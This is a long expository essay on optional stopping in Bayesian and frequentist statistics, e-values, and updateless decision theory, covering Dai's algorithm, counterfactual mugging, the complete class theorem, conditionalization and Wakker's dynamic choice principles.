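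A flat prior is improper, meaning its total is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution. A proper bell-shaped prior would not help if μ were exactly 0, because it gives that value zero probability. In *The likelihood principle*, Berger and Wolpert answer that a Bayesian who sees someone using this stopping rule may suspect that the experimenter thinks μ might be 0, and can then give that value a positive prior probability. Ville's inequality would then apply again. Fletcher objects that this makes the stopping rule informative, so the stopping rule principle no longer covers the case. The objection is correct, but anyone who considers μ = 0 a serious possibility should have given it some probability before hearing about the stopping rule.

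In 1996, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld found that the key condition for ruling out foregone conclusions is countable additivity. A prior is countably additive if the probability of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. An experimenter who collects data until a Bayesian with such a prior becomes confident in a hypothesis has a substantial chance of never stopping. Some Bayesians accept priors that are only finitely additive, which means the rule holds for finite lists but can fail for infinite ones.

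A simple example shows what can go wrong with such a prior. Someone reports a whole number n. Under hypothesis H, n is the number of tosses a fair coin took to land heads, so it has probability 1/2ⁿ. Under the rival hypothesis, n comes from a "uniform" distribution over all whole numbers, which gives each number a probability of zero. A Bayesian who starts with even odds can therefore foresee, before hearing n, that any value will make them certain of H.

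Protection is also weaker when the null hypothesis covers many possibilities. A drug trial might test whether two treatments have the same cure rate without specifying the rate. The Bayes factor then averages over a prior for the common rate, and the bound holds only on average over that prior. For particular rates, the chance of a misleading result can exceed the bound. Hendriksen and colleagues identify an exception in the Bayesian t-test, where a suitable prior for the unknown standard deviation makes the bound hold whatever that standard deviation is. This requires a stopping rule that does not depend on the units of measurement. An experimenter can stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20, for example, but not when the sum of the squared measurements does.

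Many Bayesians use default priors, chosen for convenience or by a formal rule. de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, point out that Rouder's simulation drew the true mean from the prior. If the prior is only a convenience, calibration on average over that prior is not very reassuring, and calibration can fail at the true value. The problem is worse for priors that depend on the design, such as the Jeffreys priors that differ between the coin tosser's two plans. A researcher who may stop at any time has no fixed design from which to calculate the prior, so the Bayes factor can be undefined. Bayesians who use such priors violate the likelihood principle, so they cannot use it to justify ignoring the stopping rule.

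### The design before the data and the evidence after

Both schools agree that the stopping rule matters when someone plans an experiment. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) gives an example of Bayesian planning in which each additional patient has a cost. Working backwards from the end of the trial, the planner finds the results at which stopping is better than continuing. This requires considering many results that will never occur. The planner therefore uses the whole sample space to choose the design, but interprets the data using only the observed outcome.

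The philosopher Andrew Backe defends this division in *The likelihood principle and the reliability of experiments* (1999). He treats reliability as a measure of how well a planned experiment should discriminate between hypotheses, and argues that both Bayesians and frequentists should refuse to use some optional stopping rules. Fletcher replies that this does not help a reader interpret an experiment already run with such a rule.

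*Evidence and Experimental Design in Sequential Trials* (Sprenger, 2009) argues that the stopping rule should not matter to a reader assessing the evidence. Sprenger imagines a researcher who plans 46 trials and gets 29 successes, for a disappointing p-value of 0.052. If she claims that she sampled until the 17th failure, she can report 0.036 instead. She has lied only about her intentions, which nobody can check. Announcing the rule in advance would help, but Sprenger doubts that any announcement could cover every technical fault or shortage of money. He concludes that scientists need a measure of evidence that does not depend on such intentions.

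This is a good practical argument for likelihood ratios, but it doesn't prove that stopping rules are irrelevant to evidence. The rock layer where someone found a fossil is evidence of the fossil's age, even if everyone else has to trust the finder about which layer it was.

Sprenger also offers a proof that frequentists who care about the stopping rule have incoherent preferences. Suppose a frequentist has the data but does not yet know the stopping rule. Treating the data as coming from a trial of fixed size gives a definite verdict, while waiting to learn the real rule might give either verdict. Waiting can only do harm if the definite verdict is correct, and can only help if it is wrong. Sprenger argues that the frequentist therefore needs some prior opinion about the truth to justify waiting. However, his calculation keeps the data fixed and averages over possible stopping rules. A frequentist,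 who calculates risk by averaging over the data, can reply that the proof assumes the point in dispute.

In 2013, Katie Steele tried to explain why stopping rules seem relevant. If readers learn that an experimenter was determined to continue until a hypothesis looked true, they learn something about the experimenter's motives or beliefs, which may bear on the hypothesis. Steele thinks stopping rules no longer seem relevant when the same person runs and interprets the experiment. In her example, this person is deciding between two exact hypotheses, and both errors and observations incur losses. The design with the smallest expected loss is to stop once the data favour one hypothesis strongly enough, and Steele sees nothing suspicious about the resulting evidence. Fletcher answers that one example cannot explain away every case, especially an example in which a misleading conclusion is not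 very likely.

Fletcher's own argument avoids p-values so that Bayesians cannot dismiss it as frequentist. He calls an experiment confirmationally unreliable if it has a high probability of supporting a false hypothesis. He proposes two alternative requirements. Either an experiment must meet some minimum standard of reliability, or experiments with equivalent data should differ in how much they confirm a hypothesis if their reliability differs enough. Many versions of these requirements conflict with the stopping rule principle.

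In Fletcher's example, a researcher catches fruit flies to find out whether 50% or 60% of a population have white eyes. She stops as soon as the data favour 60%, or after seven flies. If the true figure is 50%, she still has a 73% chance of ending with data that favour 60%. If she had decided to catch only one fly, the chance would have been 50%. If the first fly has white eyes, she stops there under either plan. The stopping rule principle then implies that the evidence is the same under both plans, even though they differ in reliability. Fletcher concludes that anyone who accepts the principle must deny that this kind of reliability matters to confirmation.

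He is right about the implication, but the example makes it look more harmful than it is. The 73% figure includes any support for 60%, however slight. A single white-eyed fly favours 60% by a factor of only 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and the factor is even smaller when she stops later. A Bayesian who started with even odds would therefore end up at most 55% confident in the wrong figure. When 60% is correct, the unreliable experiment supports it more often, in 85% of cases. Hearing only that the data favoured 60% would therefore provide evidence with a likelihood ratio of 85/73, or about 1.2, which is nearly as strong as a report of a white-eyed fly from the one-fly experiment.

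If two hypotheses are exact and the researcher chose them in advance, the chance that the data favour the false one over the true one by a factor of 20 is at most 5%. By Ville's inequality, this limit holds even if the researcher checks after every observation. A foregone conclusion with strong apparent support requires something more, such as an improper prior, a true value with zero prior probability, or a rival hypothesis that the researcher picked to fit the data. This suggests that the fault in Armitage's case lies more with the prior than with the stopping rule principle.

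### Bets that can stop at any time

Since about 2020, statisticians have developed a frequentist method that gives the same protection without a Bayesian prior. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. If the null hypothesis includes more than one distribution, this must hold under each. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis. An e-process is a series of such statistics, updated as data arrive, whose value when the experiment stops is an e-value under every stopping rule.

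In *E-values as statistical evidence*, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) interpret an e-value as the result of a bet. Suppose someone who doubts that a coin is fair starts with $1 and bets half of their current capital on heads before every toss, at even odds. Heads multiplies the capital by 1.5 and tails by 0.5. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is 1, so the capital is an e-process and, by Ville's inequality, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The bettor can stop, continue or change plans at any time, and rejecting fairness when the capital reaches $20 will still have an error rate of at most 5%.

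After nine heads and three tails, the capital is 1.5⁹ × 0.5³ = $4.81, whether the plan was to toss twelve times or to wait for the third tail. This equals the likelihood ratio of 4.8 for θ = 3/4 against a fair coin, because that alternative makes each head 1.5 times as probable and each tail half as probable. Neither coin tosser can reject fairness yet, but both could if the next four tosses all landed heads, which would raise the capital to $24.33.

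This freedom reduces statistical power. If someone plans sixteen tosses and gets twelve heads, the one-sided p-value is 0.038 and an ordinary test rejects fairness, but the bettor has only $8.11. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* cites a 2026 comparison of methods for trials with two treatments and yes-or-no outcomes. Conventional designs with a planned schedule of analyses detected real effects best, while e-values controlled error more flexibly with a moderate loss of power. A researcher who knows when the analyses will happen may therefore do better with a correction such as Pocock's.

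E-values are especially useful when nobody knows what the stopping rule was. In an example from Chugg and colleagues, researchers test a treatment on 50 patients and tell their boss only that the result is promising but not conclusive. He offers to pay for 30 more patients, then learns that the p-value is 0.1 and cancels the extension. The trial has 50 patients, as planned, but the p-value is no longer valid, because the boss would have extended the trial if the result had been different. With an e-value, the researchers would not need to know what he would have done. If he had gone ahead, they could also have multiplied it by an e-value from the additional patients.

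The bettor must choose each bet before seeing the toss. The example uses θ = 3/4, and the guarantee would not hold for someone who chose that value because nine of the twelve tosses had landed heads. A bettor who instead spread the stake equally over all values of θ would have only $1.43 after the same tosses. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a bettor who keeps using θ = 3/4 will eventually lose almost everything, even though the coin isn't fair. A small e-value may therefore reflect a poor bet, and it is not in general evidence for the null hypothesis.

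For this reason, it is debatable whether e-values measure evidence. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) accepts that they solve the problem of sampling until rejection but treats the question of evidence as separate. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts can get different e-values from the same data, but add that this is also true of p-values, since there are often several for the same problem.

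Frequentists get an error rate that holds under every stopping rule. Unlike likelihoodists, they can also test a single hypothesis without treating any alternative as plausible. Chugg and colleagues give the example of using a file-compression program to test whether a string of bits is random. If the program shortens 1,000 bits to 990, the e-value against randomness is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, whether or not anyone believes that the program describes how the bits arose.

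E-values fit Bayesian methods most closely when the null hypothesis is a single distribution, because any Bayes factor with a proper prior on the alternative is then an e-value. But *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that most clinical trials have a broader null hypothesis. In that setting, a typical Bayes factor is not an e-value, nor can a typical e-value be written as a Bayes factor.

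E-values offer less to likelihoodists. Chugg and colleagues distinguish the strict likelihood principle, which Birnbaum derived, from a loose version on which the evidence need only be a likelihood ratio against the null hypothesis or have one as an upper limit. All e-values satisfy the loose version, but many violate the strict one. Although e-values protect against unknown stopping rules, they do not protect against every kind of unobserved outcome. In an old example by John Pratt, an engineer measures some voltages, all below 10, and a statistician calculates a p-value. The statistician then discovers that the meter could not read above 10 and says he must redo the analysis. The engineer tells him that she had a second meter for higher readings. He withdraws the objection, but raises it again when she finds that the second meter was broken that day. The likelihood ratio for the recorded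 voltages is the same throughout, but this is not true of e-values in general.

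## How an updateless agent chooses, and when updating gives the same action

An updateless agent picks its policy by adding up results over everything it could have observed. In ordinary statistical problems, it still takes the same action as an updating agent with the same prior. In Pratt's story, the statistician keeps changing his mind about a set of voltages because of a second meter that played no part in measuring them, but that meter would make no difference to either agent. The two agents can differ if what the updateless agent would do after one observation affects what happens after another, or affects which observations it is likely to make.

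### Dai's algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks how to design an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm, S, receives an input X, which contains all the AI's memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. Dai treats the world as a computer program that runs S. The consequences of an output are whatever happens in the rest of the program when S returns it. An output can also have consequences in a program that contains no copy of S but contains something logically tied to it, such as an accurate prediction of its output.

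The AI doesn't know which program describes its world, so it works with a list of candidates and a utility function over the ways they might run. If its preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, the utility function amounts to a probability for each program and a utility for each way it could run. For each possible output, the AI estimates how the programs would run if it returned that output on input X. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

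An updating agent would first set the probability of every program inconsistent with X to zero and scale up the rest so that they add to one. Dai's algorithm leaves these probabilities unchanged. If a program never runs S on X, and nothing in it depends on what S would return, the program contributes the same amount whatever the output is, so S can ignore it. The program still counts, at its original weight, if something in it does depend on what S would return.

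In this first version, S chooses an output only for the input it has received. Dai noticed in 2010 that this can fail when the best output for one input depends on the output for another. In an example from LessWrong, someone flips a fair coin, shows it to the agent and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen the other amount had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent sees heads and is 70% sure that it would have said "$10" after tails. If it treats that as independent of what it says now, "$10" is worth 0.7 × $10 = $7 and "$20" is worth 0.3 × $20 = $6, so it says "$10". If it would have a matching belief after tails, it would say "$10" there too, so it gets $10 when it could have had $20.

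The corrected version scores whole policies. In the example there are four. Always saying "$10" is worth $10, always saying "$20" is worth $20, and the two policies that vary with the coin are worth nothing. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the general rule. Let f be a policy, E a complete description of how all the programs run, and M(f, E) the agent's probability for E if it follows f. Then

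EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum is over every possible E. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest score and, on receiving X, does f*(X). Finding f* doesn't require X at all. As McAllister remarks, an agent that remembers f* never has to calculate another expected utility.

M is hard to compute because the agent has to estimate what would follow from a fact about its own algorithm that it has not yet worked out. Dai assigned this task to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine but did not specify how it works. Functional decision theory, a related theory, represents such dependencies with something like a causal graph, an approach Dai does not endorse. Standard statistical problems avoid this difficulty because the model already specifies the outcome of each action for each parameter value.

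### Counterfactual mugging

The standard case where the two kinds of agent act differently comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and can predict people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after heads. This description follows Dai's version, in which the agent starts with $100 and values money in proportion to the amount. Nesov had heads and tails the other way round.

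| Policy | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse if asked | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An updateless agent compares the averages and pays. An updating agent that sees heads gives tails a probability of zero, so it considers only the first column. It prefers $100 to nothing and refuses to pay. Nesov stipulates that paying will change nothing else in reality, so the updating agent isn't overlooking a later reward.

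Paying can be the better policy even if Omega predicts only slightly better than chance. If Omega is right with probability r whether the agent pays or refuses, paying is worth 50 + 5,000r dollars on average and refusing is worth 5,100 − 5,000r. Paying is better whenever r is above 0.505.

Causal decision theory rates an action by its effects, and evidential decision theory rates it by what the action is evidence for. According to LessWrong, updating agents that follow either of these two leading theories refuse to pay once they know the coin landed heads, though they would have agreed if asked early enough. A causal agent would have to be asked before Omega examines it, because a later commitment cannot affect the prediction. An evidential agent would agree at any time before it learns the result of the toss.

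An updating agent may still pay if it suspects that it is the simulation Omega runs to make its prediction. Suppose the agent sees heads and gives equal probability to being the real agent after heads and the simulated one after tails. Paying costs $100 in the first case and earns the real agent $10,000 in the second, for an average gain of $4,950. An updating agent that cares about the real agent's money will therefore pay. The usual discussion of the problem and the comparison in the table assume that the agent is sure it is real.

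### Why updating usually gives the same action

In a statistical decision problem, the agent observes the outcome x of an experiment, takes an action a, and receives a utility u(a, θ) that depends on the action and on the unknown parameter. A policy d assigns an action d(x) to every x in the sample space. With a prior π(θ), the expected utility of the policy is

EU(d) = Σₓ Σ_θ π(θ) f(x; θ) u(d(x), θ).

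This is the updateless agent's score for d, and it covers the entire sample space. Now let m(x) be the prior probability of observing x:

m(x) = Σ_θ π(θ) f(x; θ).

By Bayes' theorem, π(θ) f(x; θ) = m(x) p(θ | x), where p(θ | x) is the posterior. Substituting this into the first equation gives

EU(d) = Σₓ m(x) [Σ_θ p(θ | x) u(d(x), θ)].

The part in square brackets is the posterior expected utility of the action that d prescribes at x. Changing d(x) changes only the term for x, so we can find the best policy by maximising each term on its own. The factor m(x) is positive and the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The best policy therefore prescribes the action with the highest posterior expected utility at each x, which is what an updating agent chooses after observing x.

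*Bayes estimators* (Hoff, 2013) proves the result for continuous quantities as well, with losses in place of utilities. *Theory of Statistical Inference* (Evans, 2026), which calls m(x) the "prior predictive", recommends using the result to find the best policy. For example, someone who counts the heads in twelve tosses and then chooses between two actions has 13 possible observations and 2¹³ possible policies, but can find the best policy by making 13 separate choices instead of comparing all 8,192 policies.

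The coin tosser's two plans show what this means for the likelihood principle. Suppose the agent gives equal prior probability to θ = 1/2 and θ = 3/4, and can declare the coin biased. A correct declaration gains 1 unit of utility, a false one loses 3, and saying nothing gives 0. After nine heads and three tails, the probability that θ is 3/4 is 0.828, so a declaration has a posterior expected utility of 0.828 − 3 × 0.172, or about 0.31. The updateless agent multiplies this by m(x) and gets 0.048 under the twelve-toss plan and 0.012 under the third-tail plan. The first figure is four times the second because the outcome is four times as probable under the twelve-toss plan. Both figures are positive, so the agent declares the coin biased under both plans.

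The same holds for any two outcomes with proportional likelihood functions. They lead to the same posterior, so an agent with a fixed prior and fixed utilities takes the same action after both. The agent sums over the whole sample space, but its choice still conforms to the likelihood principle. In Pratt's story, the limit on the meter's range changes the terms in that sum for voltages beyond the limit, but not the term for the recorded voltages.

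The proof requires separable payoffs, so that the utility received after x depends on what the agent does after x and not on what it would have done after something else. In counterfactual mugging, the sum is

EU(d) = ½ u(heads, d(heads)) + ½ u(tails, d(heads)),

where u is now the final balance. The choice after heads appears in both terms, and an updating agent maximises only the first.

The policy must also not change the probability of each observation. Alice's policy of taking revenge on thieves makes theft less likely, so the weight on "Bob has stolen something" differs between the policies she compares, and she cannot ignore it. Actions can still influence later observations, as when a doctor orders a test and then acts on the result, because an updating agent can handle that by planning backwards from the last decision. Alice's case is different because Bob responds to what she would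 do in a situation that has not yet arisen.

Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* makes the same division by which problems fairly test a theory. The fair problems for an updating agent are those in which its payoff depends only on how it behaves given the observations it actually gets. For an updateless agent, they also include problems in which the payoff depends on how it would behave given any other observation. According to Arbital, the two approaches yield the same policies in normal problems.

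Some minor exceptions remain. If two actions tie, the agents may break the tie differently. If x had a prior probability of zero, the updateless agent's sum gives no reason to prefer any action at x, and the updating agent cannot condition on x.

### An urn with ten balls

In Dai's second example, the algorithm reproduces ordinary Bayesian predictions without conditioning. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn, which is 0 if that probability was 1 and negative otherwise.

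If we treat the balls as distinct, there are 10! = 3,628,800 equally weighted orders in which they could come out. A policy assigns a prediction to every series of colours the agent might have seen so far. Consider the prediction q that it makes after seeing two reds. This affects the score only in the 806,400 orders that begin with two reds. The third ball is red in 302,400 of them and white in 504,000, so the contribution of q to the total score over all orders is

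302,400 log₂ q + 504,000 log₂(1 − q).

This is highest when q = 302,400/806,400 = 3/8, the proportion of red balls among the eight remaining. An updating agent reaches 3/8 by discarding all the orders that don't begin with two reds. The updateless agent keeps those orders, but q doesn't affect the score in any of them, so they don't change which q is best.

Dai gives a sample run of red, red, white, white, red, red, red and then three whites. The best predictions for this run are 1/2, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4, followed by 0 for each of the last three balls. The total score is −7.98. Any other order would give the same total, because the best predictions assign a probability of 1/252 to each of the 252 possible orders of five reds and five whites. An agent that ignored what it had seen and said 1/2 every time would score −10. Dai suggests that the algorithm could find approximately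 the right predictions by generating many random policies and keeping the one with the best average score.

### Undominated policies and priors

The agreement result assumes that the agent has a prior. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem gives a reason to think that anyone who chooses sensibly among policies will act as if they had one.

A policy is dominated if some other policy does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. Abram Demski, in *Complete Class* (2018), explains the theorem with a choice between three actions in two possible worlds. Action A is worth 2 in both worlds, B is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, and C is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. No prior makes A the best action, though neither B nor C dominates it. But an agent that flips a fair coin to choose between B and C expects 5.5 in either world, so this mixture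 dominates A.

In the finite case, the theorem says that every undominated policy has the highest expected utility under some prior. Demski's proof is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities in the various worlds. Because the agent can randomise, the line between any two achievable points is also achievable, which makes the set of achievable points convex. Now take an undominated policy at point v. With two worlds, everything that would improve on v lies above it, to its right, or both, and none of that region is achievable. A straight line through v therefore separates the achievable points from the improvements. (With more worlds, it is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.)

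The direction perpendicular to this line assigns a weight to each world. No weight can be negative, because the region of improvements extends without limit in every positive direction. Scaling the weights to add up to one gives a prior, and no achievable policy has a higher expected utility than v under that prior. In the example, the line through (1, 10) and (10, 1) contains the points whose coordinates add up to 11, so the two worlds have equal weight and the prior is 1/2 for each.

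Demski first claimed that the prior would always give every world some weight, but a reader found a counterexample in the comments. Suppose the agent must state a probability p that a coin will land heads, with a penalty of (1 − p)² after heads and p² after tails. Stating p = 0 is undominated, since any other answer does worse after tails. But an agent does best to state its own probability of heads, so only a prior that gives heads no weight recommends p = 0. In the diagram, the edge of the achievable set is curved, and the separating line at p = 0 is parallel to an axis. Demski agreed and weakened the theorem. The stronger claim does hold if there are finitely many actions, observations and worlds. The achievable set then has flat faces, so the line can always be tilted to give every world some weight.

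A policy that is best under a prior that gives every world positive weight cannot be dominated, because any policy that dominated it would have higher expected utility. If the prior gives a world zero weight, a policy can be best under it and still do needlessly badly in that world.

When payoffs are separable, the theorem and the agreement result together imply that an undominated policy is best under some prior and does what an updating agent with that prior would do after every observation to which the prior gives a positive probability. For example, the test with three possible outcomes and 1% error rates is undominated, even though it rejects θ = 0 after an outcome nine times as probable under θ = 0 as under θ = 1. If both errors are equally bad, the test is the best policy for anyone whose prior odds for θ = 1 are between 9 to 1 and 99 to 1. Someone that confident should keep acting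 as if θ = 1 after a result that moderately favors θ = 0.

In Cox's example of the two scales, suppose the package is either exactly the stated weight or exactly 100 grams too heavy. A test that rejects the stated weight when the reading is more than 128 grams over it on the imprecise scale, or more than 50 grams over it on the precise one, has the same overall rate of false rejections as the conditional test and detects more of the overweight packages. Each threshold is the point at which the reading becomes about 2.2 times as probable for an overweight package as for a correct one. An updating agent whose prior and losses call for that ratio would therefore use the same thresholds, without considering the scale that was not used.

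The frequentist and this agent get the ratio from different sources. If the precise scale turned out to be as imprecise as the other one, a statistician who wanted to keep the overall rate of false rejections at 5% would have to raise the threshold on the imprecise scale from 128 to 164 grams, while the agent would leave it at 128. The statistician's conclusion depends on the unused scale because the overall error rate is fixed, not because the policy for the whole sample space is chosen in advance, which the agent does too.

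Demski prefers the theorem to arguments that an irrational agent could lose money in a series of hypothetical bets, because dominance concerns the decisions the agent really faces. The theorem only partly justifies Bayesian methods. It does not determine which prior to use, and Demski notes that the justification is weaker when the sets involved are infinite. Another reader objected that a choice can fit some set of weights without having come from them. For example, a bargaining procedure can pick an undominated outcome, and someone can work out afterwards which weights would have favoured it. Demski broadly accepted this objection.

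When payoffs are not separable, an updating agent can end up with a dominated policy, because it gives no weight to worlds that its choice still affects. Suppose Omega plays a double version of its game, in which it asks for the agent's $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays in both cases always ends up with $10,000, while one that refuses in both always ends up with $100. An updating agent refuses in both, unless it takes its present choice as evidence of what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way. In the original counterfactual mugging, refusing is not dominated, because it leaves the agent better off after heads. Refusing is the best policy under any prior that gives heads a probability above about 99%, and an updating agent that has seen heads behaves as if it had started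 with such a prior.

### The most accurate plan is to update

A policy can prescribe beliefs as well as actions. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) compare plans for changing one's beliefs by their expected accuracy, calculated from the beliefs one starts with. They prove that, under certain conditions, the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to conditionalize, which means replacing the prior with the posterior that Bayes' theorem gives. The main condition is that the measure of accuracy be strictly proper, meaning that anyone with coherent probabilities expects their own to be more accurate than any alternative. The logarithmic score in the urn example and the squared penalty in the coin example are both strictly proper.

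*What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* (Pettigrew 2019) illustrates this with a meteorologist who knows that a hurricane has hit one of four towns. She gives Panama City 60%, Pensacola 20%, Mobile 15% and Biloxi 5%, and is about to hear whether the town is in Florida, as the first two are. If she conditionalizes, she will give the more likely of the two remaining towns 75% and the other 25%, whichever answer she gets. If she measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared errors of her four probabilities, the plan to conditionalize has an expected inaccuracy of 0.375. A plan to go to 70% and 30%, or to 80% and 20%, has an expected inaccuracy of 0.380.

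The proof has the same structure as that of the agreement result. Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, presents it alongside Peter Brown's 1976 theorem that planning to conditionalize also maximises expected utility for someone who will use the resulting beliefs to make a decision. In both proofs, the value of a plan is a sum over possible pieces of evidence. Each term is the prior probability of that evidence times the expected value, given the evidence, of the response the plan prescribes. The accuracy of the meteorologist's beliefs after hearing "Florida" doesn't depend on what she would have believed after hearing "not Florida", so she can maximise each term separately. An updateless agent that cared only about accuracy would therefore adopt the policy of updating.

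Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, shows that the result needs further assumptions about the evidence: the propositions the agent might learn must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, and the agent must be certain that whatever it learns is true. Someone who turns on the radio may learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it could be raining there without the radio mentioning it. Schoenfield proves that, in general, the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to conditionalize on having learned P when one learns P.

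Conditionalizing on a fact can give a very different probability from conditionalizing on having learned it. Suppose the prior probabilities are 10% for heavy rain, 30% for light rain and 60% for none, and the station always mentions heavy rain but mentions light rain only a third of the time. The probability of heavy rain is 25% given that it is raining, but 50% given that the agent heard about the rain from the station. The outcomes in a sample space meet Schoenfield's conditions if the statistician defines them as complete records of what the experimenter sees, so the agreement result still holds. Dai's algorithm also avoids the mistake of conditionalizing only on the fact. It works out the consequences of its output in the programs that run S on input X, which are the worlds in which the agent receives X, rather than in all the worlds in which the message in X is true.

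Pettigrew separates the claim that people should plan to conditionalize from the claim that they should conditionalize when the evidence arrives. Greaves and Wallace's argument, like Brown's, directly supports only the first claim. To reach the second, philosophers usually assume that people know in advance what they might learn, that they must plan for it, and that they must then follow the plan. Philosophers have disputed all three assumptions, and Pettigrew himself has rejected the last. These arguments for updating start by choosing the best plan in advance, which is awkward for an updating agent that dismisses plans made before the evidence came in.

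## Keeping to a plan versus ignoring branches that did not occur

When payoffs are separable, an agent that maximises expected utility under a fixed prior can both follow its best plan and ignore branches that did not occur. Agents that rank their options in some other way generally have to give up one of the two. In *Justifying Bayesianism by Dynamic Decision Principles*, Wakker (1999) uses this fact to identify where Bayesian and frequentist statisticians disagree.

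### Five versions of one choice

A box contains one card, equally likely to be any of eleven blue cards numbered 1 to 11. Someone can take $10 million for certain, or a gamble that pays $50 million if the number is 10 or lower and nothing if it is 11. Many people who take the certain $10 million also choose a 10% chance of $50 million over an 11% chance of $10 million. Wakker gave both choices to 26 people, mostly econometricians, and 18 chose this way. Five chose the $50 million option both times, and three chose the $10 million option both times.

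Nobody who maximises expected utility can agree with the 18. Let u be the utility of each amount, with u($0) = 0. The first choice implies that

u($10M) > (10/11) × u($50M).

Multiplying both sides by 0.11 gives 0.11 × u($10M) > 0.10 × u($50M), so the second choice should have gone the other way.

The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of nothing mixed into each. The 18 therefore violate independence, which requires that someone who prefers P to Q also prefer a λ chance of P to a λ chance of Q if the remaining 1 − λ chance leads to the same prospect C in both cases. Together with some more technical conditions, independence is equivalent to maximising expected utility.

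Someone could simply reject independence. But the philosopher Arthur Burks in 1977 and the economist Peter Hammond in 1988 separately found that it follows from principles about choices over time, which seem harder to reject. In Wakker's version of their argument, the choice goes through five stages:

1. The box contains a blue card, and the person chooses between $10 million and the gamble.
2. Someone drew the card from a pack of 11 blue cards and 89 red ones. A red card would have meant no choice and no money. The person sees that the card is blue, but not its number, and then chooses.
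3. The draw is the same, but the person must make an irrevocable choice one minute before it.
4. The situation is the same as in stage 3, presented as a choice between two gambles that both begin with the colour of the card.
5. The gambles are the same, but the person learns the colour and the number together. One gamble is now simply an 11% chance of $10 million and the other a 10% chance of $50 million.

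Forgone-event independence requires the same choice in stages 1 and 2, because the red cards are no longer a possibility. Wakker's motto for this principle is "Don't believe in ghosts." Past events can still matter under it, so someone who saw a film yesterday can prefer a different one today. Dynamic consistency requires the same choice in stages 2 and 3. Under context independence, the presentation of a decision should make no difference, so the choice must be the same in stages 3 and 4. Under reduction, only the overall probability of each result matters, so the choice must be the same in stages 4 and 5. Anyone who accepts all four principles must therefore make the same choice in all five stages. Since the argument works for any P, Q, C and λ, their preferences must satisfy independence.

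The 18 econometricians must therefore switch somewhere, and theorists have defended a switch at every step. Uzi Segal gives up reduction and treats two-stage gambles as different from one-stage gambles. Regret theories may violate context independence, though Wakker finds this hard to justify here, since someone who draws card 11 has missed the same $10 million in stages 3 and 4. Maurice Allais, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra give up dynamic consistency. Edward McClennen and Mark Machina give up forgone-event independence.

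Many economists use "consequentialism" to mean forgone-event independence, but Hammond used the word for a broader requirement. Hammond approved the AI-written summary of his argument in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026). In that summary, consequentialism means that if two decision trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both. Hammond's framework also assumes that some option is always acceptable. His theorem therefore describes behaviour, and cannot distinguish an agent that finds two options equally good from one that cannot compare them.

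*Conservative Updating* (2021) explains a related theorem by Paolo Ghirardato about beliefs. If an agent's preferences after each event have the expected utility form, the agent satisfies both dynamic consistency and forgone-event independence exactly when it updates by Bayes' rule.

### The broken instrument

Wakker applies the argument to a statistical test. A measurement X is normally distributed with an unknown mean μ and a standard deviation of 1. The null hypothesis is that μ is 0, the alternative is that μ is greater, and the significance level is 5%. The instrument fails half the time, whatever μ is. The statistician can tell when it has failed, and then she never rejects the null hypothesis. When it works, she can reject the null hypothesis if X is above 1.65, or she can use a threshold of 1.28 instead.

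| | Reject above 1.65 | Reject above 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| False rejections if the instrument works | 5% | 10% |
| False rejections judged beforehand | 2.5% | 5% |
| Chance of detecting μ = 2 if the instrument works | 64% | 76% |
| Chance of detecting μ = 2 judged beforehand | 32% | 38% |

This is Cox's example of the two scales with one scale made useless. Someone who knows that the instrument works should choose a cutoff of 1.65. Before that is known, both cutoffs satisfy the 5% limit, and 1.28 gives the better chance of detecting any positive μ. Under Neyman–Pearson theory, the statistician must choose a test before the observation and keep to it, so she chooses 1.28. If the instrument works and reads 1.5, she rejects the null hypothesis, although she would not have done so with an instrument that could not fail.

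She satisfies dynamic consistency but violates forgone-event independence, because the failure that didn't happen affects what she does. Wakker identifies forgone-event independence with the conditionality principle, under which she should consider only the experiment actually performed. To do this, he has to replace Birnbaum's "evidential meaning" with the consequences of decisions, where a decision can be as modest as reporting an estimate. A statistician like Cox, who accepted the overall test as a rule of behaviour but not as a reading of the data, would want to keep evidential meaning separate from the consequences of decisions.

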